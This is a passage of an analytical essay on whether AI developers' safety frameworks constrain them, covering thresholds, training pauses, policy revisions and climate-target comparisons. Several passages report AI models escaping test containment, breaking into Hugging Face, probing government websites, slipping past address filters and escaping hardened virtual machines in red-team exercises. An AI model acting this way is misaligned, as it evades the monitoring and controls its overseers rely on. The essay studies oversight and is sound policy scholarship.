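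Nothing public suggests that the safeguards delayed Opus 4, but that doesn't make them merely symbolic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting the standard in place when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need it. A developer that prepares well may have to give up little when the commitment falls due.

OpenAI also prepared before its models reached the High level. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the company outlined the safeguards, tests and security controls it was adding. That December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, and was strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

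OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) doesn't require the company to stop developing a model it rates High. It requires safeguards against misuse only at release, so OpenAI can announce the rating and the product together. The rating may help sales, since customers can take it as a sign of the model's capability. These ratings are evidence that OpenAI was using its framework, but they reveal little about how much the company would give up to follow it.

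### Disputes over whether the condition applied

The release of the February 2026 coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, led to an argument about what a High rating required. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework lists a further safeguard, which is protection against misalignment (the model pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend). OpenAI must have this protection before it uses a High model on a large scale inside the company.

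In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher recounts that OpenAI announced in a safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating. Later in the report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test for. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

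The critics' interpretation is more convincing. The framework sets out each threshold in a table, with separate columns for capability, risk and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy appears in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how a model might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, but the safeguards column doesn't make it a condition. OpenAI's interpretation has some basis, since the safeguard is presumably there to address that risk. But it makes the safeguard depend on an ability that OpenAI couldn't reliably measure, so the safeguard might never become compulsory.

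A few months later, another OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which is the kind of danger the disputed safeguard was meant to address. We can't conclude that a stricter reading in February would have prevented the break-in, because it involved a different model and running a test may not count as large-scale internal use.

Google's dispute was about whether it had to run new tests. Its framework committed it to evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test that uses abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think gives a model more time to reason, so the comparison overstates how much the underlying model improved, but the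 increase in performance still looks material.

The Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

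That inference is plausible but unproven. Google may have kept its promise, because the wording Gallagher quotes commits it to evaluations but doesn't require it to publish them. The dates and contents of the further evaluations would settle much of the argument. They would show whether Google finished the relevant tests before the February 12 launch and was slow to publish them, or launched before finishing them.

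xAI had a much more precise rule. In August 2025, it set a limit on how often a model could lie on MASK, a test of honesty, and a model that lied more than half the time couldn't be deployed. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a model that acts on its own while coding may pose a greater risk of loss of control.

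The score of 71.9 per cent was clearly above the 50 per cent limit, so the disagreement moved to which models the rule covered. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. The model may have become more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it passed. A single score just below the limit isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Astra and the two training pauses

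OpenAI's framework is much stricter about the Critical level. It requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI hadn't specified them.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

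OpenAI had written the clause so loosely that a complete halt to Astra's development and a partial one could both count as compliance. Someone who took the clause literally might have expected all development to stop that day. But OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra met the threshold, and the framework calls for specifying safeguards, which can take much less time than building them. The announcement listed several new controls, including isolated testing environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, and OpenAI could argue that this list was the missing standard.

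On August 18, OpenAI explained the slowdown more fully in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributing it to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

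The difference between the two causes matters because only the evidence about Astra concerned a capability threshold. In its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI described the two-week pause as following the break-in. It held back some larger runs for longer while it set higher standards for their training environments. The framework therefore probably had more to do with the restrictions on Astra than with the pause that made headlines. However, the restrictions came within weeks of an embarrassing incident, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have been as careful without it.

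OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28. On September 1, it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and, in the same announcement, that its safeguards were sufficient for release. So OpenAI never publicly rated a model Critical while admitting that it lacked adequate safeguards, which is when the promise to halt would have been hardest to keep.

Some of the burdens were still considerable. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored, so monitoring $100 million of computing would cost roughly another $20 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass this cost on to customers. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes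 that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even on unrelated tasks.

The second pause came in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces it to September 20, when an internal research model found a gap in the filter controlling which internet addresses it could look up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

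On September 25, OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to pause again. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause ended on October 1.

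This pause was triggered by a containment failure, not a capability threshold. A company with no framework might also have stopped training after the escape, because it would have faced the same angry officials and the same risk of another escape. If-then commitments are supposed to make a developer act before anything goes wrong, so a pause after an incident is weak evidence that they work.

### A threshold that moved before Anthropic met it

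Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI research several times as its models approached it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the next threshold used to be a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In February 2026, Anthropic raised the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the promise to make the case.

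Anthropic adjusted the definition again in April and July. The July version excludes cases where AI makes research dramatically faster but overall progress stays level or slows because of other obstacles. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold still requires the rate of progress to double, but a doubling that Anthropic expects counts as well as one it has observed. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

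Anthropic put the speed-up at less than two in its public risk report that August. METR published its own estimate of about two on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Under Anthropic's policy, the declaration committed the company to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and risk reports that outsiders review. But its duty to delay a model still depends on what it knows about its rivals. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported on November 30 may have been related to the declaration, though meeting the threshold alone didn't require a pause.

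This declaration is ambiguous evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. A company trying to avoid the threshold would probably have waited for firmer data, but Anthropic acted on a forecast. On the other hand, METR had just published its estimate, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk. The declaration also required much less of Anthropic than it might have under the old policy, because the company had already removed stronger future safeguards.

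### When the developer runs the test

A developer with a dangerous model can also avoid both keeping and revising its promise by not declaring that the model has reached the threshold. Suppose exposure would mean a loss of 30 and has a one in ten chance of happening. The expected loss from staying silent is then 3, compared with 5 for revising the promise and 100 for keeping it. An insincere developer would therefore stay silent unless it thought the chance of exposure was above one in six.

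Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, said that the earlier version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Karnofsky was defending the new policy, so he had a reason to stress the old one's faults. But companies don't often volunteer that they had a motive to misjudge their own tests.

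The final decisions also rest with people responsible for the business. The chief executive has a large say at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

Decoupling can therefore occur in testing rather than in safeguards. A company could apply every safeguard its framework requires once a model reaches a threshold, yet test so weakly that no model ever seems to reach one. This can happen without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose a model is right at the threshold, so each round of testing has an even chance of placing it below. If staff run four rounds and rely on the lowest score, they have a 94 per cent chance of a passing result. They may have a respectable reason for each repeat, such as a software bug.

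Developers can also choose when to declare a result. Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections when it launched Opus 4, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical on the day it judged the safeguards sufficient. Sensible companies prepare their safeguards before a launch, so this timing alone isn't suspicious. But if companies tend to declare that a threshold has been reached when they are ready for it, their conduct will look better than it was in a record where adequate safeguards followed every declaration.

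One remedy is to decide in advance whether to treat a model as dangerous when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's ASL-3 rule treated a model as dangerous until the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold, which makes a weak test less useful to an insincere developer. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it restricted Astra because it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. In February, it had instead treated being unable to measure an ability as a reason not to require a safeguard.

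Another remedy is to publish the tests, the number of attempts and the score that counts as crossing the threshold before anyone tests the model. Anthropic used to specify its evaluations in advance but stopped in October 2024, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise an alarm too early. It also found that its most accurate tests changed often. Given these drawbacks, a compromise would be to fix a few tests in advance, let staff add others, and require a public explanation if the company overrides the result of a fixed test.

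Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, and on balance they prefer Anthropic's new approach. Mild consequences make it easier for a developer to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission then does less to protect anyone. A framework with severe consequences probably needs someone other than the developer to run the test, or at least to see all the results.

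### What outsiders could check earlier

Whether a company prepares can be evidence of its sincerity before any threshold is reached. Suppose that spending 10 now would reduce the cost of keeping the promise from 100 to 20. A sincere company expects to keep it, so preparing would save it 80 if the commitment fell due. If the chance of that is 0.1, the expected saving is only 8, less than the 10 it would spend, and even a sincere company might wait. Once the chance rises to 0.5, the expected saving is 40, and the company has a strong reason to start.

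An insincere company that plans to revise the promise for 5 gains nothing from this preparation at either point. We should therefore expect the two companies to start behaving differently as their models approach the threshold, and outsiders should begin asking about budgets and staff then. A lack of preparation years in advance is much weaker evidence of insincerity.

By this standard, the work Anthropic did before Opus 4 is better evidence than the announcement at launch. OpenAI's public plans in June and December 2025 are also somewhat informative, but plans are easy to publish. Outsiders would learn more from dated contracts, the number of people building the safeguards, and how much computing power the company had reserved for them.

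Rehearsals would provide a more direct check. A developer could choose an ordinary model, pretend that it had crossed a threshold, and measure how long it took to restrict access and stop training. OpenAI has published some response times that an auditor could test. In August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By November, OpenAI reported that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

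Rehearsals matter because emergency measures can fail. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September escape. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had its strongest models attack its new containment. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines, which are meant to isolate one program from the rest of a computer. Outside auditors could ask for the date of each such exercise and proof that staff had fixed the faults.

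Readers can check whether a company has defined its safeguards in advance from its framework alone. In April 2025, OpenAI promised to halt at the Critical level until it had specified a standard, and it had about sixteen months to write one before Astra made one necessary. Anthropic now considers a specific list of future safeguards too rigid, and prefers to describe the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. This leaves room for better methods, but outsiders can't check whether a company is building safeguards that it hasn't named.

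OpenAI has since suggested a rule that doesn't depend on a threshold. In its September guidelines on safety cases, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If OpenAI firmly committed to this, every such run would test its sincerity, and an auditor could count the runs that continued without the documentation.

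## Whether openly revising a commitment shows that it was binding

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which no model had yet triggered. Many people concluded that the promise had never been serious, but the change could also be evidence that it was binding. A company that ignores its policy has no need to rewrite it and can leave the old text on its website. If a company changes the text publicly and accepts the criticism, the old text was probably constraining someone.

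### The argument in numbers

Call a commitment binding if it changes what the company does. Suppose a commitment has become expensive to keep, and we think it equally likely to be binding or symbolic. We guess that a company would formally revise a binding commitment with probability 0.7. It would revise a symbolic one with probability only 0.2, since it could simply ignore it. If the company then publishes a revision, the probability that the commitment was binding is:

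(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.78

The probability that an openly revised commitment was binding depends on the ratio between the guessed revision rates for binding and symbolic commitments. If companies revise symbolic commitments half the time, the probability falls to 0.58. If they revise both kinds equally often, it stays at 0.5, and the revision is not evidence either way.

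By the same reasoning, if a company doesn't revise an expensive promise, the probability that it treats the promise as binding should drop from 0.5 to 0.27. That would be absurd if the company left the promise unchanged because it was keeping it. So the argument is useful only when outsiders can't check compliance directly. It also applies only to promises that have become expensive or soon will, because any company might revise a promise to fix an unclear definition.

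The 0.2 is the least reliable guess, because nobody has measured how often AI developers openly revise promises they never meant to keep. But there is a good study of what companies did when their climate targets reached their deadlines.

### Emissions targets that disappeared

Jiang, Kim and Lu, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. They took the targets from surveys by CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures. They kept only those that ran for more than three years and covered over 80 per cent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

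Of the companies, 633 (61 per cent) reported that they had achieved their targets and 88 (9 per cent) reported that they had failed. The other 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting on an unfinished target before the final results were due. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared".

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports, for example, that when 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention the airline's target for that year. Finnair had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

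A target that disappeared was not always missed, since some companies replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. As a group, these companies cut emissions about as much as those that achieved their targets, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for some of the disappeared targets from companies' published emissions, and 63 per cent of those would have been failures. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 per cent happened in 2020.

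Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), and all three companies had already admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. The researchers found no coverage of the disappearances. Failing a target had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, even though companies' media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced these targets.

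Admitting a missed target may even have been a worse strategy than keeping quiet, because it risked headlines that could hurt the share price. After headlines about their missed targets, shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did about 6 and 4 per cent worse than expected over roughly two weeks, though two cases could easily be a coincidence.

We can roughly estimate from these figures how often companies retreat openly. If the 63 per cent applies to all 320 disappeared targets, about 200 were failures. Adding the 88 failures that companies reported gives about 290. Only 26 companies admitted falling short in a sustainability report, which is about 9 per cent of that total. Open retreat was therefore rare, as the argument about revision requires.

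The study can't show whether insincere companies were less likely to admit missing a target, because companies that had tried hard and failed may have kept just as quiet as those that had never tried. Missing a target is also different from rewriting it beforehand. And people watch a leading AI developer much more closely than an airline with a forgotten emissions target, so the developer would find it harder to drop a well-known promise quietly.

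### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 drops that commitment and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

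Several of Anthropic's former promises became recommendations, the most important being security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models. Williams and Freund note that it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers, along with a reference to cyber operations, without giving a reason. Cyber operations had only ever been under assessment, but the omission looks odd after the break-ins later that year.

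Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, the officer in charge of the policy, the channel for staff to report violations and the yearly outside check. Besides the risk reports and the roadmap of safety goals, it added a promise to try to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at a similar cost. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

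Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic weakened only its promises about future safeguards. Losing the promise to pause worried them less than it might have, because they already doubted that Anthropic would keep it and because it had always had an escape clause. But they point out that it's now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't keep its remaining promises.

The escape clause had become easier to use well before 2026:

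| Version | When Anthropic could proceed with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | When a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards; Anthropic would then admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
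| 3.0 (2026) | By default for the strongest future safeguards, unless Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant rivals can show strong safety |

The 2024 clause applied only if a rival crossed a threshold first. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), observes that Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross one. A company with a usable exit doesn't need to rewrite its policy, but the old exit might not have been open to a company in the lead. Using it would also have been awkward. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

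### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its tests had proved ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Its example of ambiguity was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

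Anthropic had never fully defined its highest safety levels, so it could have defined them in a way that made them easy to meet. It said in its announcement that it rejected this option because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. An insincere company would have found the option very attractive, because hardly anyone outside could have told that the definitions were too weak. Rejecting it is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, though the company itself chose to tell us about it.

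Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter. Futurism quotes him telling *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a reason to think that pausing alone is a bad idea, but it doesn't show that the company was ever going to do it.

The most detailed account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. He is defending his own design, but much of what he reports supports the view that the old policy constrained people. He believes Anthropic's filters against weapons questions became harder to get past than they would have been without something like the policy. This took work from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities. When staff considered loosening the filters, someone would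 often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next published report.

The higher levels affected planning too. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required security by then without a pause, potentially of years, or a comparable slowdown. He considered the change urgent and wished it had come much sooner. If he was right, Anthropic accepted at least some of the old policy's drawbacks while it worked on the new one.

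But Karnofsky also believed that AI companies weren't planning to pause on their own, whether or not Anthropic changed its policy. On his account, the policy affected which safeguards people built and how they spent their time, but it would not have stopped the company.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it abolished that threshold. The old text was evidently close to requiring something of Anthropic, as we would expect if the commitment was binding. But this is also when a company that wouldn't accept the requirement would want to remove it.

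### What staff had told outsiders

Karnofsky concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments.

Critics reply that Anthropic's own staff had created the impression that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast. Habryka says some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When someone complained that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered in writing that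 the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the policy drew its lines, not promising that the lines would never move. His words could mean that, but most people would not have read them that way. A promise to pause whenever a condition is met means much less if the company can change the condition on the day it is met. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, but they agree that the company failed to correct a widespread impression that the pause was binding.

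The employees probably believed what they said, since people don't usually defend a document that warmly if they think it's for show. But employees can sincerely believe in a commitment that their leaders regard as provisional. The company gains either way, because the employees' belief makes outsiders more willing to work with the company or join it.

Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz wrote that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later," but still expected Anthropic's future promises to carry less weight. An open revision is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would be unwilling to accept this loss of trust.

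### Changes that few people noticed

Anthropic hasn't announced all its changes so prominently. In 2023 it promised to define AI Safety Level 4, its next set of protections, by the time it reached Level 3. It dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its safety policy, on March 31, 2025. Less than eight weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections.

Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog entry for version 2.1, which explains that the company had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because it would add needless complexity (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). But the shorter note on Anthropic's website described the update as minor. It mentioned a new promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever safeguards went up a level, but not the old promise this replaced. A journalist pointed out the missing promise on the day Opus 4 came out.

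One can defend the change itself. By then the policy had some thresholds beyond Level 3, so Anthropic hadn't abandoned the whole idea, but it no longer promised to work out the more detailed tests in advance. Someone who relied on the website's summary would not have known that Anthropic had dropped this promise.

Anthropic's review of its first-year lapses shows how a company can openly disclose its lapses and still change its rules to match its conduct. Anthropic changed its practice in response to only one of the four lapses. For the other three, including the late round of evaluations, it changed or clarified the rule. For example, the new policy noted that Anthropic couldn't yet calculate a safety margin the old one had called for. Anthropic also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

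Each of these changes may have been sensible, but if a company usually changes its rules when they conflict with its conduct, the rules don't bind it much.

The unexplained cuts that Stelling and colleagues found at xAI and Google DeepMind are even less open, since readers could discover them only by comparing two versions. We should therefore avoid treating all revisions alike. The 0.2 in the calculation makes sense only for a revision that the company explains prominently, not for one that it merely lists in a changelog or for a sentence that it deletes without notice.

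### Other reasons to revise in public

An insincere company may also have good reasons to revise openly, such as avoiding fines. California can now fine developers for violating their own frameworks, so even a company that never took its policy seriously has reason to remove promises it expects to break. But legal pressure doesn't always produce openness. By Jiang and colleagues' figures, 34 per cent of targets disappeared in countries that require environmental disclosure, against 22 per cent elsewhere. They suggest that when the pressure is higher, letting a target vanish may be less damaging than missing it.

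California's law is probably not the main reason Anthropic removed its promise to pause, although Version 3.0 came eight weeks after the law took effect. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it handles legal requirements in separate documents, and it has published a compliance framework for that purpose. One could test the legal explanation by checking whether that framework ever contained the promise. If it didn't, the California law gave Anthropic much less reason to remove the promise from its voluntary policy, though general laws against misleading customers and investors would still have given it some.

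A stronger rival explanation is that Anthropic expected scrutiny. Everyone who follows AI safety knew about the pause commitment, so Anthropic couldn't have released a model in breach of it without an outcry. Even an insincere company in that position would prefer to change the text early and explain itself calmly. Anthropic's record fits this account rather well, since it explained at length why it dropped its best-known promise but noted the removal of an obscure one only in the changelog.

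A company may also be bound by its procedure for changing a policy without being bound by the policy's contents. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of *TIME*'s report, notes that Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously. A company could follow all these steps and still drop every promise as soon as it became inconvenient. The public would at least find out, which has some value, but a change that the board had refused would be better evidence of whether the promises themselves were binding.

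Finally, a company can win praise for the revision itself. Companies got better ratings for announcing climate targets, and Finnair had new targets ready when its old one disappeared. Anthropic announced its risk reports and roadmap together with the end of the pause. Williams and Freund say their first reaction was rather negative and that these additions helped change their minds. They may well be right about the merits, but an insincere company would also want to announce something new when it withdraws a commitment.

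When outsiders watch a developer this closely, 0.5 seems a better guess than 0.2 for the probability that it would openly revise a symbolic commitment. This lowers the probability that the old commitment was binding from 0.78 to 0.58.

The word "binding" also hides an important distinction. Suppose we consider three possibilities equally likely at the start: the company would really have paused, the policy shaped its work but would never have made it pause, or the policy was symbolic. A company that was prepared to pause has less reason to remove the promise in advance, so give it a 0.2 chance of doing so. Give the second kind of company 0.7 and the symbolic one 0.5. After a public rewrite, the probabilities are:

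| Possibility | Before the rewrite | Chance of rewriting | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have paused | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Shaped the work, but wouldn't have paused | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Symbolic | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and a company that was once prepared to pause might honestly come to believe that pausing alone would do harm. Still, the rewrite seems to be evidence that Anthropic's policy affected its work, and evidence against the idea that Anthropic would have stopped because of it. Karnofsky's account also supports this.

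### Later versions and the pause of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but didn't restore the promise to pause. In version 3.1 it responded to readers' questions by clarifying that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, which added no obligation. Version 3.2 added a check by letting the Trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

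Version 3.3 is harder to classify. Under version 3.0, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold is harder to meet in one respect, because a model must be able to stand in for scarce world-class specialists, but easier in another, because the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19's. A researcher would therefore have to guess whether to code the change as stronger or weaker. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better.

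Anthropic treats its roadmap goals more openly than most companies in the emissions study treated their targets. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the original wording and deadline of each goal the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had until January 2027 and was only moderately confident of success. It reported finishing in October 2026, but it judged the result itself. Another early goal was just to launch some ambitious security projects, which Anthropic had done by April. The archive will be a better test of openness once Anthropic misses a difficult goal.

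On November 30, Eadicicco reported a pause in Anthropic's general releases. Nothing in the company's policy clearly required the pause, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which Amodei announced it, has a section on the company's "voluntary actions". Anthropic's promise to pause had been in place for over two years without a pause, and the company then paused nine months after dropping the promise. This resembles the reverse decoupling that Desai describes, in which an organization does more than its policy requires.

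This also bears on Mowshowitz's prediction that Anthropic would go ahead almost regardless of risk whenever stopping would be expensive. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost to itself. In early December the pause was only days old and covered general release, not training, so it was too soon to hold him to that promise.

On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research, which triggered several of the new policy's commitments for the first time. As of December 2, it had not rewritten them. If Anthropic carries them out as written, that will be much better evidence that its policy is binding than any revision could be.

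## Safety-minded employees as a check on empty policies

Anthropic's staff will know long before the public whether the company carries out the commitments that fell due in November 2026. If it doesn't fully meet them, staff can object, resign or tell someone outside the company. A company that expects them to do so has a reason to follow its policy even if its leaders adopted it only for show.

Safety-minded employees are harder to satisfy than investors or journalists. Investors rewarded unused incentive plans about as much as used ones in Westphal and Zajac's study, and journalists covered only three of the 88 missed climate targets that Jiang and colleagues found. Both groups mostly had to rely on what companies published, whereas an employee can see whether outside testers got two weeks with a model or three days. Experienced safety researchers are also scarce, and rivals would hire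 them, so losing several at once hurts a developer. Some of them took the job partly because of the safety framework, so they will mind if it turns out to be empty.

### From noticing a gap to making it public

In the earlier example, a developer promises outside experts two weeks with each model and gives them three days. An employee first has to notice this, which requires knowing both the promise and the launch calendar. The engineer who sets up the testers' accounts may never have read the framework. An employee who does notice must then conclude that the company broke its promise. Vague wording makes this harder, so it protects a company from challenges by its own staff as well as by outsiders.

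Next, the employee has to raise the problem with someone who can change the launch date, and has to believe that doing so won't end their career. Managers may fix the problem at this point without the public ever hearing of it. If they don't, the employee can resign, but this puts little pressure on the company unless the employee is hard to replace, several people leave together, or others learn why. Going public is the most demanding option because it requires evidence, legal protection and an audience that cares.

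A breach is much more likely to be exposed when many people know about it. If each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 18 per cent with ten people and 98 per cent with 200. In the earlier example of a developer hiding a dangerous test result, staying silent was no longer in the developer's interest once the chance of exposure passed one in six, so ten people would be just enough. Real employees don't act independently, though, because they hear the same justification from the same managers, and each may assume that a colleague will speak up.

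### An agency whose new staff believed in the policy

Employees can also change an organization slowly, without making threats. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) is a long-running field study of a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had formally adopted a budgeting system with explicit rules for allocating money, but its officials kept allocating money by their own judgement. To keep up appearances, the agency needed people who understood the system, and the professionals it hired believed in the rules. As these professionals gained numbers and influence, the agency began to follow the rules it had adopted for show.

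This example covers only one agency, and the change there depended on the newcomers being more committed to the policy than existing staff and rising high enough to affect budgets.

The first condition may not hold at AI developers. At Anthropic, the people most attached to the original framework probably joined early, and the company has grown enormously since. If recent recruits came mainly for the pay or the technology, Tilcsik's process could run in reverse, and a policy that once shaped decisions could become merely symbolic.

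### What AI ethics staff managed to change

Hiring people who care about safety achieves little if nobody has to listen to them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of secrecy agreements or their company's lawyers, so the sample may be missing those with the most to report.

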